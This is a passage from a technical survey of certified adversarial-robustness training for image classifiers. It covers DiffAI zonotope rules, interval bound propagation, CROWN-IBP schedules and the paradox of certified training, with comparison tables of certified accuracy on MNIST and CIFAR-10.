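- zDiag keeps the dependence at slope 1, so that x ≤ y ≤ x − l. This is sound because ReLU(x) − x is 0 for positive x and −x for negative x, which never exceeds −l.
- zSwitch applies zBox if u < −l and zDiag otherwise.
- zSmooth averages the two, with weight λ = u/(u − l) on zDiag and 1 − λ on zBox, which gives λx ≤ y ≤ λx − 2λl.

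The average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, and the same is true of lower bounds, so zSmooth needs no separate proof. Each rule encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram and adds one new error term to cover the distance between its upper and lower sides.

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, written as x = 1 + 2e₁, zSwitch applies zDiag because u is larger than −l. The weight λ is 3/4. The table includes the DeepZ rule for comparison. It also includes the difference y − x, which a later layer could compute if a residual connection carried x past the ReLU.

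| Rule | Output y | Range of y | Range of y − x | Area of the parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ReLU(x) | [0, 3] | [0, 1] | – |
| zBox | 1.5 + 1.5e₂ | [0, 3] | [−3, 4] | 12 |
| zDiag | 1.5 + 2e₁ + 0.5e₂ | [−1, 4] | [0, 1] | 4 |
| zSmooth | 1.5 + 1.5e₁ + 0.75e₂ | [−0.75, 3.75] | [−0.75, 1.75] | 6 |
| DeepZ | 1.125 + 1.5e₁ + 0.375e₂ | [−0.75, 3] | [−0.75, 1] | 3 |

zBox is exact for y alone, and zDiag is exact for the difference. Which is better depends on what the following layers do with the neuron, and a rule that looks at one neuron at a time has no access to that. DeepZ, published later in 2018, uses the same slope as zSmooth and the same lower line, but its upper line is only half as far above the lower one. For given l and u it is therefore never looser than zSmooth.

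zSwitch always selects the smaller of its two parallelograms, since their areas are u(u − l) and −l(u − l). The disadvantage appears when training moves a neuron past the point where u = −l. Suppose u stays at 2. With l just below −2, zSwitch applies zBox and the output range is [0, 2]. With l just above −2 it applies zDiag, and the range is suddenly [−2, 4], although the weights have hardly changed.

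zSmooth gives about [−1, 3] on both sides of that point. It also joins up with the stable cases. As l approaches 0, λ approaches 1 and the distance −2λl between the lines vanishes, which leaves y = x. As u approaches 0, both λ and the distance vanish, which leaves y = 0. Neither zBox nor zDiag manages both: zBox jumps when l reaches 0, and zDiag when u does. zSmooth achieves this at some cost in precision, because its parallelogram is never smaller than the one zSwitch selects. DiffAI thus contained a remedy for jumps in the bound three years before Jovanović and colleagues named such jumps as an obstacle to training.

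### Hybrid zonotopes and hBox

A network with tens of thousands of unstable ReLUs would accumulate as many error terms. The hybrid zonotope, which DiffAI took from earlier work on numerical programs by Goubault and Putot, keeps their number fixed by giving each neuron a private error as well as the shared ones:

xᵢ = μᵢ + rᵢvᵢ + Eᵢ₁e₁ + … + Eᵢₘeₘ.

A hybrid zonotope with no shared terms is a box, and one with every rᵢ at zero is an ordinary zonotope. An affine layer sends μ to Wμ + b, r to |W|r and E to WE. The shared part stays exact, while the private part follows the interval rule and loosens as interval bounds do. The term *hybrid zonotope* has another meaning in control theory, where *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) uses it for a set with N additional two-valued variables, equivalent to a union of 2ᴺ convex polytopes.

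The four ReLU rules have hybrid versions called hBox, hDiag, hSwitch and hSmooth. They compute the same parallelogram but store the new error in rᵢ, so they add no columns to E. In hDiag, for example, the centre rises by −l/2, rᵢ grows by −l/2 and the neuron's row of E does not change.

hBox became the most important of these for the later debate. At an unstable ReLU it sets the centre and the private radius to u/2 and clears the neuron's row of E. At a stable ReLU it keeps the row, whereas plain interval propagation has no row to keep. That difference makes hBox strictly tighter than intervals, provided that the perturbation starts out in E. If it starts out in r instead, there is nothing to share and hBox computes the same numbers as interval propagation.

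In the small network, hBox gives tighter bounds than intervals when the ReLUs are stable. When both are unstable, the two methods give the same output bounds, [0, 4]. Adding 2 to the input of each ReLU makes both stable, since a + b + 2 and a − b + 2 are never negative. The output is then 2a + 4, and hBox finds its exact range, [2, 6], while intervals give [0, 8]. If we add 1.99 instead, both ReLUs are unstable again and the hBox range jumps to [0, 7.98]. Jovanović and colleagues later proved that hBox has this kind of discontinuity in general.

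Their version of hBox uses back-substitution and can be slightly tighter than the forward version. Suppose an unstable neuron h lies in [0, 1], and two stable neurons in the next layer both compute h + 5. Back-substitution gives a difference of 0 between them. The forward version has already turned the uncertainty in h into a separate error term for each neuron, so it can only bound the difference within [−1, 1].

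### Training on boxes and testing with hybrid zonotopes

DiffAI used one domain, boxes, to train networks and another, hSwitch, to certify them. Using a simpler domain for training saves computation. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ verified 97% of the MNIST properties that Singh and colleagues tried at ε = 0.1, but it took 133 seconds on average, far too long for a training step.

*PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras et al., 2020), a separate implementation of DiffAI, repeated DiffAI's comparison of the two training domains on the same architectures. These included fully connected networks, a residual network called Skip, and four plain convolutional networks, ranging in size from ConvSmall, with 3,604 hidden units on MNIST, to ConvSuper, with 88,500.

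For each image, the method puts a box around the output set and finds the corner farthest from the correct answer. It multiplies the loss at that corner by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary loss on the clean image. Ayers and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.007 (a little under 2/255) on CIFAR-10. Their ReLU rule for hybrid zonotopes uses the DeepZ parallelogram and stores the error in r. They used hybrid zonotopes to certify all the networks, including those trained on boxes.

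| Dataset | Network | Clean, box training | Clean, hybrid training | Certified, box training | Certified, hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 96.8% | 96.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 98.0% | 98.2% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| MNIST | ConvMed | 98.2% | 97.6% | 86.4% | 11.4% |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 98.8% | 98.2% | 86.0% | 25.8% |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 27.6% |
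| MNIST | Skip | 99.0% | 99.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 49.6% | 51.2% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | 63.8% | 61.4% | 28.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMed | 64.2% | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 64.0% | 62.0% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSuper | 66.4% | 64.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Skip | 60.0% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 26.0% |

Ordinary training produced no certificates on any of the twelve networks. Box training did far better than hybrid training on seven of the eight plain convolutional networks, even though the certificates were computed with the hybrid domain. On the eighth, ConvSuper on CIFAR-10, both methods were close to zero. On the fully connected and residual networks, the two methods were within about a point of each other.

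Clean accuracy hardly differed, and the hybrid-trained ConvSmall resisted this attack, still classifying 97.6% of MNIST images correctly under PGD. But training on the tighter set had not produced weights for which that set was small. Ayers and colleagues noted that hybrid zonotopes had done worse than expected on larger networks, and left explaining it to future work. The weight of 0.1 on the bound may have contributed, since it leaves the ordinary loss dominant, but box training worked with the same weight.

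### Adjusting precision inside residual networks

*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) extended DiffAI to networks several times larger than any with a comparable certificate. It added "abstract layers", which change only the description of the set, not the network's ordinary computation.

A correlation layer moves the private errors of selected neurons into new columns of E. The set stays the same, but later layers can now cancel those errors. For the neuron h above, this makes both copies of h + 5 equal to 5.5 + 0.5e, so their difference is exactly 0. One heuristic correlates the k neurons with the largest upper bounds, and another correlates neurons at regular positions. To save memory and time, a decorrelation layer removes the columns whose entries have the smallest absolute sum and adds their absolute values to r.

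One design for ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer residual network, starts the analysis with 32 shared terms. It cuts them to 8 after the first layer and to 4 after the first residual block, then switches to a plain box after the second block. It adds 10 new terms just before the fully connected layers. These adjustments apply only during training. All the networks also have a correlation layer before the last affine layer, which is used in both training and testing and makes the analysis of that affine layer exact.

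Mirman and colleagues trained ResNet-Tiny on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under four training schemes, with and without this design. Under ordinary box training, which uses a box centred on the image, the design lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 19.6% to 19.2%. It raised certified accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points under the other three schemes, which start with a smaller box around a point sampled from the perturbation set and enlarge it until it fills the set. The abstract layers lengthened an epoch under box training from 105 to 209 seconds. In a separate comparison under a fifth scheme, a design with many more correlation layers took 345 seconds per epoch and certified 19.2%, against 19.6% for the sparser design and 17.7% with neither design. With one figure per setting, gaps this small are weak evidence, but the results show no sign that more precision steadily improves training.

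Box training also had trouble with deep networks. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, training diverged and ended at 10.2% accuracy, about chance for ten classes. Sampling smaller boxes was enough to train the same network to a certified accuracy of 20.5%. Adding abstract layers reduced that to 18.5%, although clean accuracy rose by a point. In very deep networks, the bounds can grow too large for the computer to represent before the analysis reaches the output. For such cases, Mirman and colleagues added a loss on intermediate layers that penalises overlap between the intervals of different neurons.

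Their best result for each architecture was as follows.

| Network | Neurons | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 303 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 260 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 233 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 527 | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 176 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 727 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

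ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 reached these figures with only one abstract layer, before the output. Mirman and colleagues suggest that such networks first learn to be robust along the short paths that residual connections provide, then use the longer paths where doing so doesn't make robustness harder to prove. DenseNet-100 was too large for hybrid zonotopes even in testing, so its certificates come from boxes and may understate its robustness. Training of ResNet-Large stopped after 100 epochs because each epoch took so long.

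The extra size did not increase certified accuracy. At the same radius, Mirman and colleagues also report a convolutional network with 4,852 neurons and three ReLU layers. It classified 42.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 24.9% with hBox, more than any network in the table. Their best convolutional network, with about 230,000 neurons, certified 27.2%.

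## Interval bounds outperform tighter ones, 2018–2019

Until late 2018, researchers mostly treated interval bounds as a baseline or a way to save time. Gowal and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, then presented interval training as a method in its own right at a NeurIPS workshop. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to larger networks and longer runs. Interval bounds certify almost nothing on an ordinary network, yet training on them gave higher certified accuracy than the linear programming and zonotope methods on most of the benchmarks tested.

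### The training recipe

Simply minimising the interval bound from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues instead minimise a mixture of two losses,

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_cert,

where L is the ordinary loss on the clean image and L_cert the loss computed from the interval bounds. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which amounts to ordinary training. After a short warm-up, κ falls linearly to ½ or 0 while ε rises linearly to its target. On MNIST the warm-up lasts 2,000 steps and the ramp-up 10,000, out of 60,000 in total. On CIFAR-10 the ramp-up takes half of the 100,000 steps.

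Raising ε gradually keeps the intervals from exploding. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1, and every interval entering a ReLU is centred on zero. An affine layer then multiplies the radius by 10 and the ReLU halves it, so the radius grows fivefold per layer. After four such layers, an ε of 0.4 becomes a radius of 250. Bounds this wide make the certified loss enormous, and the easiest way to lower it is probably to shrink the weights until every image gets the same logits, which gives a loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3, with ten classes. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Gowal and colleagues found that no network trained without the ramp-up exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score from predicting the digit 1 for every image.

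The intervals grow faster in larger networks, which therefore need a more carefully chosen schedule. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues, 2020) added another term to the loss to make interval training faster and more stable.

The shifting weight κ protects clean accuracy. A network can make its bounds small by responding weakly to its input, which also makes it worse at telling classes apart. The ordinary loss counteracts this. Gowal and colleagues found that lowering κ slowly balanced clean and certified accuracy better.

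Merging the last affine layer with the logit differences, as described in the first section, removes the looseness caused by bounding each logit separately. To measure the effect, Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes at ε = 0.4, ten times per setting. They also compared cross-entropy with the softplus loss of earlier work, which applies ln(1 + exp(dᵢ)) to each wrong class separately. All runs used the ramp-up. The table gives the median accuracy that interval bounds certified.

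| Network | Softplus | Softplus, merged | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.91% | 73.79% | 74.33% | 75.06% |
| Medium | 79.76% | 80.04% | 81.90% | 81.98% |
| Large | 81.68% | 81.97% | 83.61% | 83.67% |

Merging helped the small network most, but made almost no difference to the other two when they were trained with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy added about two points even on the large network. The ramp-up mattered far more than either change, because training without it left nothing to certify.

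The training radius can differ from the test radius. On MNIST, the best network for a test radius of ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best networks for 0.2 and 0.3 were trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius.

### The comparison with linear programming

On CIFAR-10, the small network had 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000 and the large one 230,000. The small and medium networks match the small and large convolutional networks of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with Wong and colleagues' method for comparison, but could not scale it to their own large network.

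A network trained on one bound is often hard to certify with another, so this comparison used a complete verifier for every network. The verifier encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether each unstable ReLU is on. A commercial solver had 10 minutes per image. If it ran out of time, the image counted as certified only if the linear programming relaxation could certify it.

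The last column below gives the best single-network result they found in the literature for the full test set at the same radius. These results come from various architectures and verifiers.

| Dataset | ε | Clean, linear program | Certified, linear program | Clean, intervals | Certified, intervals | Certified, earlier literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.99% | 98.94% | 97.77% | 96.33% |
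| MNIST | 0.2 | 96.78% | 92.73% | 98.34% | 95.52% | 89.79% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 86.48% | 73.08% | 98.34% | 91.95% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 63.99% | 50.04% | 70.16% | 50.02% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.97% | 20.79% | 49.49% | 32.04% | 21.78% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 81.90% | 62.04% | 85.18% | 62.40% | 62.44% |

The advantage of interval bounds grows with the radius. On MNIST it is less than one percentage point at ε = 0.1 and almost 19 points at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the network trained with the linear program correctly classified only 73.84% of images under PGD attack, barely more than the verifier certified. The other images were real errors, so a better verifier could not have raised the network's certified accuracy by much.

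At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the two methods tied, and Wong and colleagues' residual network remained ahead of both. The tie may also overstate how well interval bounds perform. Gowal and colleagues trained Wong and colleagues' method themselves and, despite using a stronger verifier, obtained 3.4 points less than the 53.41% that Wong and colleagues had reported for the medium architecture.

The comparison with DiffAI provides less evidence about the choice of bound, because DiffAI also trained with boxes. Its best published result on MNIST at ε = 0.3, for networks comparable to the small one, was 80.6% certified accuracy on 500 images. The small interval network reached 89.75% on the full test set. Both withstood PGD on about 91% of images, so the complete verifier may account for much of the difference. The published CIFAR-10 radii were not comparable because DiffAI measured ε after normalising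 the pixel values.

### Network size and computing time

An epoch of ordinary training for the small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. Interval training took 3.5 seconds, PGD training with seven steps 8.5 seconds, and the linear programming method two minutes, even with random projections. Gowal and colleagues used the time saved to train larger networks for longer and to search more widely for good settings. Their headline results therefore reflect both the bound and the speed of computing it.

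Results for each network size partly separate the two. The linear programming figures in the table below were published by Wong and colleagues, who used their own bound for certification. The interval figures come from the complete verifier.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Certified, linear program | Certified, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 95.52% | 97.03% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Medium | 96.33% | 97.77% |
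| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | – | 97.68% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 56.90% | 89.75% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Medium | 54.34% | 90.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | – | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 47.25% | 43.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Medium | 53.41% | 45.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | – | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 20.75% | 27.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Medium | 16.57% | 27.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | – | 32.04% |

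MNIST at ε = 0.3 gives the clearest evidence for interval training itself. When both were checked with the complete verifier, the small interval network beat the best linear programming network by more than 16 points. Its 100 epochs would take about six minutes at the speed quoted above, so neither network size nor long training can explain the result. However, the methods differed in training schedule as well as in the bound.

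On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, interval bounds lead by 6.3 points on the small network, and the large network adds another five. Some of this lead comes from computation. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs in batches of 1,600 images on 32 of Google's tensor processing units. A run of 350 epochs in batches of 50 reached 28.30%, compared with 32.04% for the full run. They did not report a comparison at this radius with equal network size and training time.

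At a radius of 2/255, linear programming training beats interval training by 3.7 points on the small network and 8.2 on the medium one, despite its weaker verifier. Interval training matched the retrained linear programming network only with the large architecture. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the tighter linear programming method gives slightly better feedback at small radii.

Interval bounds take little computation, so researchers could also use them on larger problems. Gowal and colleagues trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.13%, while random guessing would give 0.1%. It classified only 15.96% of clean images correctly, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training.

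### The paradox of certified training

Gowal and colleagues concluded that good certified accuracy does not require tight relaxations. Later researchers observed that tight relaxations can be harmful, which Jovanović and colleagues called the paradox of certified training. When one relaxation gives tighter bounds than another on a fixed network, training to minimise the tighter bound often produces a network with lower certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on one architecture, and intervals, the loosest, gave the highest certified accuracy.

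The finding is about training, so tight bounds can still be useful for verification. It is also a tendency with exceptions, such as CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, in principle, a strictly tighter relaxation cannot do worse. They take the weights that maximise the accuracy certified by the looser relaxation. The tighter one certifies at least as many images with those weights, so its maximum is at least as high. If training on the tighter bound produces a worse network, gradient descent has failed to find weights that would do at least as well as the looser bound's.

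Gowal and colleagues noticed in 2018 that interval training did as well as or better than training with the learned verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues, even though that verifier includes interval bounds as one setting. They took this as a sign that robust networks are difficult to train with more complicated methods.

### How the network adapts

Gowal and colleagues explained the success of intervals mainly by the network adapting to the bound. A bound that is loose on arbitrary weights need not stay loose, because training changes the weights to shrink it. To illustrate this, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in the plane. Around one point, they compared the outputs reached by densely sampled inputs with the box computed from the interval bounds. The box was far too large at first, but it had tightened by step 200 and again by step 800.

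They also compared the certified accuracy from interval bounds alone with that from the complete verifier, on the networks behind their headline results. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the complete verifier added less than 0.2 points. It added 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 1.75 on SVHN. The exception was again CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where intervals certified 44.12% and the complete verifier 50.02%. Networks thus adapted least to interval bounds in the setting where interval training had no advantage.

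Most filter weights in the first layer of the interval-trained networks were close to zero, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that interval training strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. This would explain why larger networks helped. But the linear programming method produced even sparser filters, so the looser interval bound was not the more restrictive one here.

Adaptation explains how such a loose bound can work at all. It explains less convincingly why intervals beat tighter bounds, because networks adapt to those too, as in the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues.

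## Combining interval and linear bounds, 2019–2021

Interval bounds are very loose early in training, before the network has adapted to them, and linear bounds take too much computation for large networks. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined the two in a method called CROWN-IBP. The name refers to both a bound and a training schedule. The bound uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The schedule starts training on this bound and gradually replaces it with plain interval bounds.

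### The CROWN-IBP bound

Most of CROWN's computation goes into running back-substitution from every hidden layer to find l and u. CROWN-IBP avoids these runs:

1. A forward pass with interval arithmetic gives l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. CROWN's rule turns each l and u into an upper and a lower line.
3. A single back-substitution runs from the merged logit differences to the pixels.

For a network with L layers of n neurons and K classes, CROWN takes on the order of L²n³ operations, because it carries a matrix with n rows back from every hidden layer. CROWN-IBP carries back a single matrix with K rows, which takes on the order of LKn² operations. An ordinary forward pass takes Ln². With 6 layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 classes, and ignoring constant factors, CROWN takes 36 billion operations, CROWN-IBP takes 60 million and the forward pass takes 6 million.

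CROWN-IBP has a further advantage on convolutional networks. When CROWN starts from a hidden convolutional layer, it has to multiply two convolutions together, and graphics cards have no efficient operation for that. CROWN-IBP starts from the small last layer, so it can use the standard transposed convolution throughout. On one MNIST network, training took 17 minutes with intervals, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP, and almost 45 hours with the linear programming method of Wong and colleagues, even with random projections.

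CROWN-IBP needs less computation than CROWN, but its bounds are somewhat looser. In the small network from the first section, the sum s = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) never exceeds 2. Suppose a further layer computes r = ReLU(s − 3), which is therefore always 0. Interval arithmetic gives s ≤ 4 and so r ≤ 1. CROWN first finds s ≤ 3, which means the new ReLU is always off, so it gets r = 0. CROWN-IBP uses the interval range of s − 3, which is [−3, 1], and so treats the ReLU as unstable. Its upper line is r ≤ s/4, and substituting s ≤ a + 2 gives r ≤ 3/4. Jovanović and colleagues found the same order on a normally trained MNIST network, with tightness scores of 0.73 for intervals, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP and 3.36 for CROWN.

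This order can reverse once a network has trained on intervals. Zhang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks that way and tried to certify them with three kinds of bound:

| Dataset | ε | Certified with DeepZ bounds | Certified with CROWN | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.10% | 92.95% | 94.17% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 54.63% | 75.83% | 92.63% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.23% | 34.74% | 89.32% |
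| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.02% | 0.43% | 83.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 55.36% | 63.15% | 76.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.06% | 39.17% | 41.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8.56% | 17.32% | 26.66% |

At ε = 0.4, CROWN could certify almost none of the MNIST images that intervals certified, because of how it picks its lines. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with appropriate lines is always tighter than intervals and can lower the verified error of interval-trained networks. In the small network, for example, the range for s lies inside the interval range when the lower lines have slope 0, but not when they have slope 1.

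### The schedule from one bound to the other

For each wrong class, let d_IBP be the interval bound on the wrong logit minus the correct one, and d_CROWN-IBP the CROWN-IBP bound on the same difference. Zhang and colleagues mix them with a weight β between 0 and 1:

d = β·d_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β)·d_IBP.

The training loss is κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_cert, as in interval training, but L_cert is computed from the mixed d. The mixed d is a valid upper bound, so L_cert still bounds the worst-case loss. For example, if d_IBP = 3 and d_CROWN-IBP = −2, β = ½ gives d = 0.5. With two classes, the certified loss is 0.97, compared with 3.05 for intervals alone.

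During the ramp-up, β falls linearly from 1 to 0 while ε rises to its target. After that, the loss uses only interval bounds, so the backward pass that computes the linear bounds is no longer needed. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, however, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout because linear bounds were already known to do better there.

The schedule is meant to help early in training. Interval bounds on a network with random or ordinarily trained weights are so loose that the loss gives the optimiser little useful guidance. A tighter bound keeps the loss in a reasonable range while the network learns weights that give tighter interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the interval and CROWN-IBP bounds during the ramp-up, on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. CROWN-IBP was much tighter at the start, but the difference had almost disappeared by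 the end.

They then compared the schedule with interval training on the large architecture of Gowal and colleagues. For each method, the table gives the result with the best certified accuracy among three settings of κ. They certified each network with the bound used at the end of its training and did not run a complete verifier.

| Dataset | ε | Clean, intervals | Certified, intervals | Clean, CROWN-IBP | Certified, CROWN-IBP |
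|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.92% | 97.25% | 98.83% | 97.76% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 97.88% | 95.25% | 98.18% | 95.87% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.88% | 91.53% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 97.26% | 85.20% | 97.83% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.78% | 44.81% | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 31.03% | 21.88% | 33.94% | 23.20% |

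Both methods finish by minimising the same kind of interval loss, except at 2/255. The gain, almost four points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, must therefore come largely from the weights that training with the tighter bound had reached before the switch to interval bounds. A tight bound can be useful during training even where it makes a poor final objective.

At 8/255, the interval-trained network certified 26.48% with intervals and 27.09% with the stronger verifier, both below the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues had published. Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues that the published result had required an additional PGD loss, which this network was trained without. The 27.09% is still well above the 21.78% that Wong and colleagues reached with linear programming, but barely above the 26.67% that Dvijotham and colleagues reached with a learned verifier at a slightly smaller radius.

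The schedule also made training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained many smaller architectures with ramp-ups of different lengths. On ten small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, without the clean loss, the worst interval-trained network certified 62.58% of images and the worst CROWN-IBP network certified 75.44%. In one setting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an interval-trained network certified 2.07%, while the worst network trained with the schedule certified 23.34%.

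### Which bound to finish on

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared the full schedule with training that keeps β at 1. On CIFAR-10, the better choice depends on the radius:

| ε | Final β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 (intervals) | 64.17% | 53.79% | 47.74% |
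| 2/255 | 1 (CROWN-IBP bound) | 70.98% | 59.83% | 53.78% |
| 8/255 | 0 (intervals) | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| 8/255 | 1 (CROWN-IBP bound) | 40.57% | 34.21% | 26.66% |

At 2/255, staying with the CROWN-IBP bound improves all three measures by six points or more. At 8/255, finishing on intervals raises certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06%. This comparison is less controlled, because Lee and colleagues produced the lower figure with their own implementation and took the higher one from Zhang and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues trained on intervals alone, they certified 29.14% at 8/255. Interval training still does better in that comparison, but by less, which suggests that differences in training account for some of the 6.4-point gap.

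The two networks at 8/255 are almost equally accurate under attack, but certified accuracy is 1.5 percentage points lower than that for the network that finished on intervals and 7.6 points lower for the other. Each network was certified with its own bound, so a complete verifier might recover some of the difference. The network trained on the tighter bound may therefore be less inferior than its certified accuracy suggests.

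Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) later confirmed the dependence on the radius with a much larger search in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They tuned the starting and final values of β together with the other training settings, using 300 trials per benchmark. The final β strongly affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where higher values worked better at 2/255 and values near zero were essential at 8/255. With a complete verifier, their tuned CROWN-IBP networks reached up to 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, five points more than interval training. At 8/255 they reached 34.41%, slightly less than the 35.35% from interval training. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the paper followed the field's practice of tuning on the test set.

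### The over-regularisation hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that training with linear bounds over-regularises the network. Regularisation is anything in training that keeps a network simple, usually by keeping its weights small. Small weights tighten every bound, but if they are too small, the network cannot separate the classes.

They based the conjecture on a small four-layer MNIST network, with ε rising from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. For its second convolutional layer, they recorded the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron, which measures how much the layer can widen an interval. Under the linear programming method of Wong and colleagues, this sum did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 it began to fall slightly and the share of images the method could not certify began to climb. Under the CROWN-IBP schedule, the sum rose throughout training, and certified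 accuracy held up at ε = 0.3.

The proposed cause is the complexity of the bound. Interval training is equivalent to ordinary training of a somewhat larger ReLU network whose inputs are the lower and upper ends of the perturbation set, and gradient descent works well on such networks. The dual network of Wong and Kolter is more complicated and treats stable and unstable ReLUs differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the optimiser has difficulty finding good weights for the resulting loss and shrinks the weights instead.

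More evidence comes from small radii, where stronger regularisation can help. Some CROWN-IBP networks had certified almost every training image but did noticeably worse on test images, a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues retrained two of them with an explicit penalty on the absolute values of the weights:

| ε | Network | Certified without penalty, training set | Certified without penalty, test set | Certified with penalty, training set | Certified with penalty, test set |
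|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | P | 99.99% | 94.37% | 99.02% | 96.40% |
| 0.1 | O | 99.95% | 93.98% | 98.66% | 95.98% |
| 0.2 | P | 98.60% | 93.94% | 96.27% | 94.52% |
| 0.2 | O | 98.46% | 93.36% | 95.92% | 94.28% |

At ε = 0.1, the penalty raised the better network to about the level of the best linear programming network, which certified 96.33%. This fits the idea that linear bounds regularise implicitly, and that this regularisation helps at small radii but hurts at large ones.

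None of this shows that shrinking weights cause the poor results. The weight measurements cover only one layer of one network, and the weights could be smaller because the optimisation is failing for another reason. The hypothesis also fits only part of the CIFAR-10 comparison. Over-regularisation should reduce clean accuracy, and the network that stayed on the CROWN-IBP bound does have lower clean accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, however, its clean accuracy is almost seven points higher, so the interval loss restricts the network more there. Lee and colleagues later attributed the schedule's success to a smoother loss, and Jovanović and colleagues showed that the CROWN-IBP bound can jump as the weights change.

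### Parameterised ramp activations

Lyu and colleagues observed that interval training also restricts a ReLU network by leaving most of its neurons dead, meaning that they output zero. A ReLU maps an interval that lies entirely below zero to the single value 0, so turning a neuron off is an easy way to stop uncertainty from passing through it.

Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with ParamRamp, a parameterised ramp that is flat at first, then rises, then becomes flat again. The parameter sets the height at which the rise ends. A range of inputs can therefore give a single output at the top of the ramp as well as at the bottom. If the top is at 1, any input between 2 and 5 gives the output 1, so the neuron carries a nonzero signal even though its output interval has no width.

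Along with the ParamRamp activation, Lyu and colleagues introduced LBP, a bound that is tighter than intervals and scales better than CROWN. Networks with ParamRamp outperformed ReLU networks and reached the best certified accuracy then known on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The improvement suggests that interval training is limited partly by how the bound interacts with the activation function.

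### Linear bounds on any computation graph

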